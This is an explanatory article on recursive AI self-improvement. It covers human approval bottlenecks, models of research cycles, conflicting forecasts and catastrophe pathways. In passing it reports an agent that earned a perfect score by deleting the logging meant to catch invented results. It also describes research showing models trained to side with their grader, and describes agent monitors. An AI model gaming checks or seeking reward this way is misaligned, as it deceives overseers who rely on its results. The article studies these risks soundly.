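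This supports the claims that requiring approval limits the pace and that a team can remove the requirement. But the team was building an ordinary software product, and Lopopolo does not say that the team's methods would lead to RSI. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that recursive improvement will come from many AI capabilities that together remove friction from research, rather than from one system that rewrites itself. If so, each approval is a source of friction, and a company could reach RSI by removing approvals one after another.

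### Can AI write the improvements?

AI can write most of the code, but it usually needs a person to say what the code should achieve. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track the share of AI R&D done by AI. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work in July and had Claude models grade how far AI had automated them. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously as of August.

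Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, so this could change soon. But even in that work, people gave Claude high-level instructions and supervised the result.

Most of the code that companies deploy also doesn't make models more capable. It may fix a payment page, keep the chat service running or draw a chart for a meeting. Kwa gives the example of a colleague at METR who could now redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Releasing such code instantly doesn't help to build a better successor, so a company could release thousands of AI-written changes a day and have no self-improvement loop.

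### A 100-day research cycle

Even when a change would improve the next model, approval is only one of the steps that take time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one step on the whole process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the step's share of the original time, and *s* is how many times faster the step has become. If a step takes 30% of the time, even speeding it up infinitely makes the whole process only 1.43 times as fast.

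Suppose that one round of research takes 100 days, with 30 days of coding, 15 of review and release, 40 of waiting on compute, and 15 of deciding what to do. These figures are invented, but they show how the steps interact:

| What changes | Coding | Review and release | Compute | Deciding | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 15 | 40 | 15 | 100 | 1× |
| Release becomes instant | 30 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 85 | 1.18× |
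| Coding becomes ten times faster | 3 | 15 | 40 | 15 | 73 | 1.37× |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 58 | 1.72× |
| All human time disappears | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2.5× |

Instant release alone makes research 1.18 times as fast. Once coding is ten times faster, instant release cuts the cycle from 73 days to 58, making research 1.26 times as fast. Approval therefore matters more as AI speeds up the other steps, but the cycle still takes 40 days even with no human time left.

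Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another, but a company can review one change while it tests another, so instant release may save less than 15 days. The law also measures how long a round takes, not how much it achieves. If faster coding gave researchers time to prepare better experiments, each round might produce a bigger improvement from the same 40 days of compute.

The evidence suggests that compute is a tighter limit than approval. O'Shei points out that testing an idea takes time on a cluster however quickly someone writes the code, so faster engineers increase demand for the hardware. Cotra estimates that Anthropic may have had to speed up its researchers tenfold to double its pace, which supports the same conclusion. Anthropic says that large-scale research depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly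 it gets the results.

### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

The 100-day example probably understates how long approval would take if AI multiplies the amount of code. It assumes a fixed 15 days for review, but the wait grows as reviewers get busier.

Suppose a team can review ten changes a day. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average number of days from a change's arrival to the end of its review as 1 / (10 − arrivals per day).

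| Changes arriving per day | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average time to get through review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |
| More than 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

If reviewers can handle ten changes a day, going from nine submitted changes a day to 9.9 makes the wait ten times as long. If AI tripled a team's output from eight changes a day to 24, the backlog would grow by 14 a day. After 20 working days, 280 changes would be waiting, enough to keep the reviewers busy for another 28 days.

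Suppose such a backlog stretched review and release to 60 days in the 100-day cycle. With coding ten times faster, the cycle would take 118 days, longer than before AI. Removing approval would cut it to 58 days and double the pace. Approval could be the main limit for a team in this position.

Anthropic does not seem to be in this position. Its eightfold rise in code per engineer counts only merged code, which has already been through whatever review the company requires. Kwa calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, code output could have doubled at most. But Kwa also suggests that researchers may no longer have time to read the code if AI speeds up coding enough. Some of the rise could therefore come from less careful review.

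A team can also shorten the queue while still requiring human approval. Its reviewers could start with the changes that matter most and set aside those that are barely useful. AI reviewers could find most of the faults before a person looks at the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. If each round had taken a person a working day, the review would have taken at least ten weeks. A person could still approve the final version the next morning.

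*Harness Engineering*, a response on Martin Fowler's website to Lopopolo's piece of the same name, similarly argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it is most important, and need not eliminate it.

### Which approvals does automated deployment remove?

Continuous deployment removes human approval of individual software releases. It does not start a training run, put a new model into a company's agents or decide what the company should work on. Software can update an ordinary website thousands of times during a full-size training run, but the model stays the same until the new weights are ready.

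People also kept important jobs on Lopopolo's team, where they set priorities, turned users' feedback into tests of whether the work was finished, and checked the outcomes. The agents could take a feature from a single prompt to a merged change, but they passed decisions that required judgement to a person. Lopopolo warns that this level of automation depended heavily on how the team organised its code and tools, and that other teams should not expect the same result without similar investment.

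Faster work can make it harder to decide what to pursue. Anthropic says that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, so removing human approval before deployment could just add to the backlog of ideas awaiting a decision.

Whoever allocates compute has even more influence over the pace. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by moving compute to other uses. In their example, capabilities research gets 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. That cut would leave the company less than a third as much compute for this research, even if it deployed every code change automatically.

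A company could automate these decisions too, by letting an AI system set research goals, allocate the compute budget and install the next model. That would be a much bigger step than continuous deployment. It would require AI with better research judgement, or a company willing to accept worse decisions in exchange for speed.

Approvals outside the company would remain. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people are too quick to dismiss the court cases, regulations and old computer systems that slow the spread of AI through the economy. These obstacles would do little to stop a company from improving its own models, but they could keep the rest of the economy from changing as quickly.

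### Would faster releases make the gains compound?

Approval could affect a self-improvement loop in two ways, by changing how much of each gain reaches the successor or how long the gain takes to get there. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats these separately. Whether gains build on one another depends on a reproduction number:

*R* = χ × *a* / σ

- χ is the operational closure, the fraction of AI-generated research gains that reaches the successor.
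- *a* is the recursive gain, which measures how strongly better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing were lost on the way.
- σ is the rate at which research gets harder as AI becomes more capable. (It is unrelated to the σ for substitution between labour and compute.)

*R* works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case. A small extra improvement leads to a larger one later if *R* is above 1, but its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

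Suppose the recursive gain is 1.5 and the hardening rate is 1. If half of the potential gain reaches the successor, *R* is 0.5 × 1.5 / 1, or 0.75. If the company raises that fraction to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2. The loop has crossed the threshold even though the AI is no better at research, because the company now wastes less of the potential gain.

The best theoretical case for the deployment argument is that human review limits progress. Burtsev names it as one of the bottlenecks that may get tighter as AI produces more. If good changes wait for approval until they are out of date, removing approval could save them and push *R* above 1.

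But removing approval could also lower closure. Reviewers delay good changes, but they also reject bad ones that may otherwise spoil an experiment or fail a later test. In Burtsev's account, a highly autonomous process can have low closure because its output fails evaluation, and a process involving many people can have high closure if they work efficiently.

If approval only delays changes and never blocks a good one, removing it does not change *R*, because the delay is not in the formula. A loop with an *R* of 0.75 would still fade, but sooner.

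The delay does affect the speed of growth once *R* is above 1. An improvement can't help with the next round until it is part of a working successor, so an extra gain can grow at most *R*-fold per cycle. This gives a maximum growth rate of ln *R* / τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. Doing more research within each cycle brings the loop closer to this limit but not past it.

The next table applies the limit to the 100-day cycle, with *R* at 1.2:

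| Cycle | Length | Most that an extra gain could grow in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 days | 1.9-fold |
| With instant release | 85 days | 2.2-fold |
| With no human time | 40 days | 5.3-fold |

"Machine speed" would therefore mean the speed of the whole cycle, including experiments and training, not the speed at which AI writes code. The same reasoning suggests that a deliberate delay before a new model starts work could slow the loop. Dean and Larsen discuss how their system for tracking compute could help verify such "RSI deployment lags".

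Nobody has measured the quantities in Burtsev's formula well enough to calculate *R* for any company. His scenarios assume a present closure of 0.5 and a half-year delay, and he chose the other values to illustrate different outcomes. An *R* above 1 might not last, since research may get harder as an approach nears its limits. In the example, *R* would fall from 1.2 to 1 if the hardening rate rose from 1 to 1.2.

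### Updating an agent without a training run

The best reply to these objections is that a company can improve an agent's scaffold without waiting for new weights, and the agent can then use its better tools and instructions to write further improvements.

Lopopolo's team worked partly in this way. When Codex struggled with a task, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it, often as a document, a tool or an automatic rule. Some rules produced error messages with instructions for the agent on correcting its mistake, so one fix could help with all later work. ZenML reports that the team also had Codex study OpenAI's prompting guides and write instructions for producing good prompts. The team then used those instructions to write prompts for improving the code.

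Approval can take up most of a cycle this short. Suppose an agent spends an hour writing a better tool and an hour testing it, then waits 22 hours for approval. Instant approval would cut the cycle from 24 hours to two, making it 12 times as fast. The gain is far larger than the 1.18-fold gain in the research example because this agent doesn't have to wait for a long experiment.

Gains from rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model tend to level off. If each round yields 80% as much improvement as the one before, the total can never exceed five times the first gain, and ten rounds provide 89% of that limit. Those ten rounds take ten days with approval and less than one day without it. Removing approval is useful because the company gets nearly all the benefit about nine days earlier, but it does not stop the gains from shrinking.

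Scaffold updates could still strengthen the slower loop. A better scaffold makes the present model more productive while it helps develop the next one, and each new model gives the scaffold a more capable model to run. The limit may also be higher than past experiments suggest, particularly if agents can build up useful knowledge in their notes and tools over many months. Lopopolo's team stored its plans, design decisions and technical standards alongside the code for this reason, but says it does not know how well such a system will stay coherent over years.

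The deployment argument would be much stronger if someone showed that an agent with fixed weights could keep getting better at AI research for months without people diagnosing its weaknesses. On Lopopolo's team, people still did much of that diagnosis.

### The speed gained and the check lost

Removing approval makes releases faster, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Suppose the 100-day research cycle includes 200 code changes, 1% of them have a serious fault, and human reviewers catch 70% of those faults. On average, 0.6 faulty changes would get through per cycle with approval, and two would get through without it. By removing approval, the company would do research 1.18 times as fast but let through more than three times as many serious faults per cycle.

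The faults could cancel out the gain in speed. Instant release saves 15 days a cycle, but if a fault ruins an experiment, the company may have to repeat the 40 days of computing. If approval prevents one such loss every two cycles, it saves an average of 20 days a cycle, so removing it would slow research.

Lopopolo's argument that corrections take little effort is reasonable when a fault shows up quickly and the team can undo it, but someone still has to make the correction. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. The team later wrote down its standards and gave most of the cleaning to agents. Corrections take more effort in research code, where a fault may never show up as an incident.

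AI can also exploit a missing check. In one experiment, researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the logging the researchers used to detect invented results. An automatic pipeline that checked only the score would have accepted this change, but a person reading it might well have seen what was wrong. If AI systems had harmful goals, losing such checks could be far more dangerous.

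AI reviewers can replace some of the lost protection, though the current ones may not be suitable as the only check. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it automatically reviews every pull request and deliberately lets its reviewer miss a few more faults, because engineers would ignore a tool that raised too many false alarms. This is sensible for a tool that assists people, but if nobody else reads the code, each fault it misses does more harm.

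Companies can also monitor what agents do instead of approving it in advance. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that a live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person. This may be a good use of reviewers' time if the monitors rank the cases well, but the figures do not measure how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

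Human approval is sometimes a weak check. Lopopolo says that people can review most of the agents' clean-up changes in under a minute. A review that short may catch an obvious mistake but is unlikely to catch a subtle one. If such a change has waited a day for review, removing the approval step saves a lot of time and loses little protection.

The case for keeping human review is much stronger for the few decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting a full-size training run or giving a new model access to the company's systems. If a company produces a new model every 26 weeks and takes one of those weeks to decide whether to use it, removing that week would make the cycle only 4% faster. It would also remove the last chance for a person to stop a flawed model before it starts building its successor. Kaplan writes that, given how uncertain alignment still is, "we must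 avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

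## Why do informed people disagree about how close it is?

Informed people disagree partly because they are forecasting different events, and partly because they differ on how soon AI will develop good research judgement. Most people on both sides expect AI to do nearly all the coding and run most of the experiments. The evidence so far fits more than one answer about how quickly it will learn to do the rest.

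### What each forecast predicts

Some of the best-known forecasts predate the autumn of 2026. METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model in February, and Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, published an estimate in May. Others came after METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as did Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Salvaggio quotes another from November by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The table also includes an estimate from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, whose author calls such guesses unstable.

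| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI R&D | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown |
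| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | A couple of months away, as of November 2026 |
| Kwa | Automation of 99% of AI R&D | Around 2032 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Company target of March 2028 |

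Clark's event requires only that a system could plausibly build its successor, even if no company has let it do so. The AI Futures Project's milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, compares AI working alone with people working alone. A company could reach it and still keep its human researchers, because people and AI together might do better than either alone. Kwa's 99% leaves a small part of the work to people, and that part could still limit how fast the whole proceeds.

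OpenAI's target is weaker than full automation. Fortune (2026) describes the target as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, so OpenAI could meet it before Clark's event happens. Anthropic has not given a date, but Der Spiegel (2026) quotes it as writing that RSI systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Clark and the Redwood author forecast fairly similar events by the same deadline, yet Clark's probability is about twice as high.

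### Did OpenAI meet its first target?

OpenAI probably met its first target for automating research, but the target was loose. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements.

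Under OpenAI's definition, an intern has to handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so an agent that only occasionally finished such tasks might qualify.

The agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't disqualify the system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, but that measures how long the agents ran rather than how much useful work they did.

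The second target is much harder because a researcher has to decide what to study. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, even as they took on more of almost every other kind of research work. So meeting the first target on time is only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second.

### How one group moved its forecast to 2027

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had become only slightly shorter. The group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, less than three months later, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

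METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single reason. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
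|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

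The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Several rely on data about Anthropic, so an error in that data would shift their dates together. The straight-line methods also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

The February date is the least convincing, because it comes from the model that had just predicted METR's result poorly. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence makes the model fit current data. But if the model missed the acceleration for some unknown reason, the remaining runs could be wrong about next year too. The authors looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

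The update also depends on METR's main estimate of 1.9. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising.

Mowshowitz thinks people were right to shorten their forecasts but is puzzled that one report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

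### What 25 researchers expected

The disagreement was already clear a year earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

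- Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.
- Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles.
- Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.
- Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

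Nearly everyone accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible. People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome.

The researchers also discussed whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government intervention. The paper separately reports that 17 of the 25 researchers expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

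The most common reason for secrecy was that a public model would also help competitors. Another was limited compute, since a company can't use the same chips for customers and its own research at the same time. A former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies have to show growing revenue to keep raising money.

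Some participants expected a compromise in which companies would sell weaker versions and keep the full models for themselves. Anthropic has since done something similar by limiting Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If this becomes common, people outside the companies will have to judge progress from models that are worse at AI research than the ones the companies use themselves.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts. People who already took the subject seriously may also have been more willing to talk about it.

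### Will training supply research judgement?

The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI developing very good research judgement within about a year. The AI Futures Project's straight-line method assumes that this judgement, which the project calls "research taste", will keep improving at its recent rate. If judgement depends on something that current training doesn't provide, its improvement could level off.

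One argument for a fast transition assumes that people will find a way to automate judgement, but not that current training provides it. A reply on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, starts with AI that can do all research engineering. From that point, people working without AI might need about five years to build a system that could do the rest of AI research. With the AI's help, they would presumably need less time. If it tripled the pace of research, for instance, five years would become 20 months.

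But the five-year figure is a guess, and limited compute for experiments could prevent a threefold speed-up. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues also doubted that language models could produce ideas that transform a discipline. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the best ideas in advance.

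This objection applies most to models that learn by imitating text. Reinforcement learning can reward an unusual idea, but only if the grader recognises its value. Two other participants likewise thought AI would find it easy to come up with ideas but hard to tell the good ones from the bad. A professor in the study was more optimistic, describing much of AI research as a vast search through choices about how to build and train a model. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, given enough compute and a score to optimise.

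In September 2026, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, responded that companies were now much closer to such leaps. He cited Anthropic's charts showing that AI does a growing share of research, but that share could grow without AI doing the creative part.

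Clark also thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. One reason Clark gives is that nothing more impressive has replaced "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played ten years ago, as the standard example of machine insight. AI has produced much stronger mathematics since Clark wrote that in May, which weakens the doubt about originality. But research directions are harder to check than proofs, because it may take months to find out whether one works.

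Some researchers question whether AI research should ever proceed without people. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind points out that AI systems still need people to say what to optimise. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue for "co-improvement", in which people and AI do the research together. Under either view, progress could still be very fast, even with people setting the goals.

### Do benchmark gains carry over to open-ended work?

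Clark's case rests on rapid improvement across many benchmarks, though Clark admits that each has flaws. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, where agents enter past data-science competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

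Salvaggio objects that such tests cover only work with checkable answers, which is also the work reinforcement learning improves most directly. The gains are real, but they don't show that AI is getting better at everything else it would need in order to improve itself. Salvaggio also argues that running more agents may add little variety, because copies with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas.

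Salvaggio's main evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents kept pursuing failing approaches to open-ended research questions. It tests the disputed skill directly, so it deserves more weight than another high coding score. But it covered only two papers, and the agents ran on models from before the autumn. It also doesn't measure how quickly such weaknesses disappear, which is the subject of Clark's argument.

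Someone can accept both the benchmark trend and the objection. The Redwood author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an even chance of completing easily checked software tasks that take people years or even decades, but put the probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

Experts also disagree about whether skill at AI research would carry over to the rest of the economy. CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, found that some consider it self-evident that it would, while others expect AI to need costly new data for each field. The answer depends on how much data an AI system needs to learn an unfamiliar task and whether the field requires slow trial and error. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier, which requires progress on both.

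### Do bottlenecks move or bind?

CSET's account comes from a closed workshop in July 2025 that brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half. The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would develop. CSET describes four:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10 times as productive, then 100, then 1,000. Faster progress soon removes any remaining bottlenecks.
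- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are not enough to keep the gains compounding. Capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some activities, and the ones it can't do limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

The same evidence can support more than one of these views. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that better ones would soon fix the problem.

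Good results are just as ambiguous. If AI automates more research tasks each month, one person may conclude that it will soon automate the rest. Another may think that AI has been doing the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, and will soon run out of them. Until progress slows, it is hard to tell whether there is no bottleneck or research hasn't reached it yet.

A more recent example comes from OpenAI's research organisation, where several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. Someone who expects an explosion can count this as a bottleneck that AI removed. But OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict.

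In CSET's view, new data may not settle the dispute in advance, because both sides can explain away a surprising result as temporary. The November forecasts are a partial exception, since METR's report changed the minds of people who had expected slower progress. However, most of them already thought an explosion was likely at some point, so they changed when they expected it rather than how they thought automation works.

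### Who gains from a short forecast?

AI companies can profit from the belief that their models will soon improve themselves. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public about two weeks after METR's report, at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. Clark and Altman also have a large stake in their companies' success. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) warns that some of Anthropic's charts come from its investor presentations, but still concludes that a crude form of the loop has begun.

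A company's commercial interest is a good reason to discount its choice of evidence, but that interest doesn't always favour a short forecast. A company that reports rapid acceleration may attract regulation or have to apply stricter rules under its own safety policy. In August, Anthropic's public estimate of its acceleration was lower than METR thought the evidence supported.

Forecasters outside the companies have interests too. The AI Futures Project uses its November forecast to argue for pausing or slowing frontier development, and that argument is more urgent if the danger is one year away rather than ten. Academics may have reasons to be sceptical in public. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that people who raise these ideas at a university risk looking like crackpots, and a professor said that academic culture rewards criticism.

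The split between companies and universities could also come from what people have seen. A former frontier-company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Believers may also be more likely to take jobs at AI companies. The interviews can't separate the effects of experience, incentives and self-selection.

### How have earlier forecasts done?

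*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most closely watched forecast. It describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed. It would therefore be unfair to count every delay as a failed prediction.

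In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, the preliminary figure was about 75%. Individual measures varied widely around these averages. According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the authors themselves estimated that uplift from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. AI companies' revenue was at first 80% of the predicted level but later exceeded it.

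By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's result that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, the estimate of AI's contribution to research had gone from far behind the forecast to ahead of it. Some of that change is probably real, but such a large swing suggests that the estimates are unreliable.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. By November, Kokotajlo expected the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Changing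 a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but such large changes within a year mean that the current dates should have wide margins of error.

People who expected slower progress have often been wrong about software. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued strongly against using METR's time horizons to justify very short forecasts. In 2026 its author added a note saying, "It looks like I was wrong!" Early that year, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A model with an estimated 12-hour horizon appeared within weeks, and by November METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week.

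One frontier-company researcher in the interview study guessed that a 40-hour horizon might take another five doublings. METR estimates that AI reached that horizon in about 14 months. This is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress on software tasks, but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to choose good research problems, because METR's time horizons don't measure that skill.

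## How could such a loop cause a catastrophe, and what stands in the way?

A self-improvement loop could cause a catastrophe in at least four ways. The first three can begin while people still direct most of the research. AI could speed up research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has tested for them. A model that helps to train its successor could pass on its flaws. Companies could make progress internally that governments and outside researchers can't see. Fourth, one organisation could gain a lead nobody else can challenge, though this probably requires a loop that sustains its own acceleration.

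Safety researchers fear recursive self-improvement in combination with agents that people can't control. Self-improvement alone is not dangerous, as Scribner (2026) notes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*. The main safeguards are policies that AI companies wrote for themselves and can change.

### Abilities that arrive before the tests

AISI warns that automated research could bring forward AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that developers might not be able to measure these abilities and build safeguards in time. This could lead to a catastrophe in four steps:

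1. AI speeds up research, so stronger models arrive sooner.
2. A new model gains a dangerous ability, but the existing tests are too easy to measure it, or the testers run out of time.
3. The company gives people access to the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one.
4. Someone uses the model to do serious harm, or the model does harm while carrying out a task.

Suppose a company produces a new model every 26 weeks and needs ten weeks to test it and fix any problems. If AI doubles the pace of development, testing takes up ten of every 13 weeks. If the pace doubles again, the next model is ready after six and a half weeks, before testing on the last one has finished. Hiring more testers helps only with work they can do in parallel.

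Outside testers already work under tight limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic's own tests are also becoming less useful. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with less confidence, because models had maxed out its best task-based tests.

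Cybersecurity is an early example of an AI ability advancing faster than people can respond. Defenders used Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. The bottleneck then shifted from finding flaws to fixing them.

A catastrophe would not require a closed loop. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low.

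### Flaws that pass to a successor

A model that helps build its successor may write some of the training data, design the tasks, build the graders that score the answers and help interpret the tests. Through this work, it can pass its own flaws into the successor's training without intending to. For example, a model that overlooks a certain kind of mistake in its own work may build graders that overlook it too.

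One serious flaw would be reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader will reward. It is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users want. If researchers convince a model that graders prefer a certain style of code and it starts writing in that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may think the user would like the style too.

To deal with this, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models further on artificial documents stating as fact that the grader wants one thing and users or developers want another. If a model believes this and sides with the grader, a wish to serve the user no longer explains its behaviour.

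The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, but it comes from a single run of an older model, and safety training might have weakened the effect.

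In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In a simplified example of how this could happen, training consists of 10,000 attempts at tasks, divided evenly among environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten environments, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. A habit that works everywhere has 10,000 chances in both cases.

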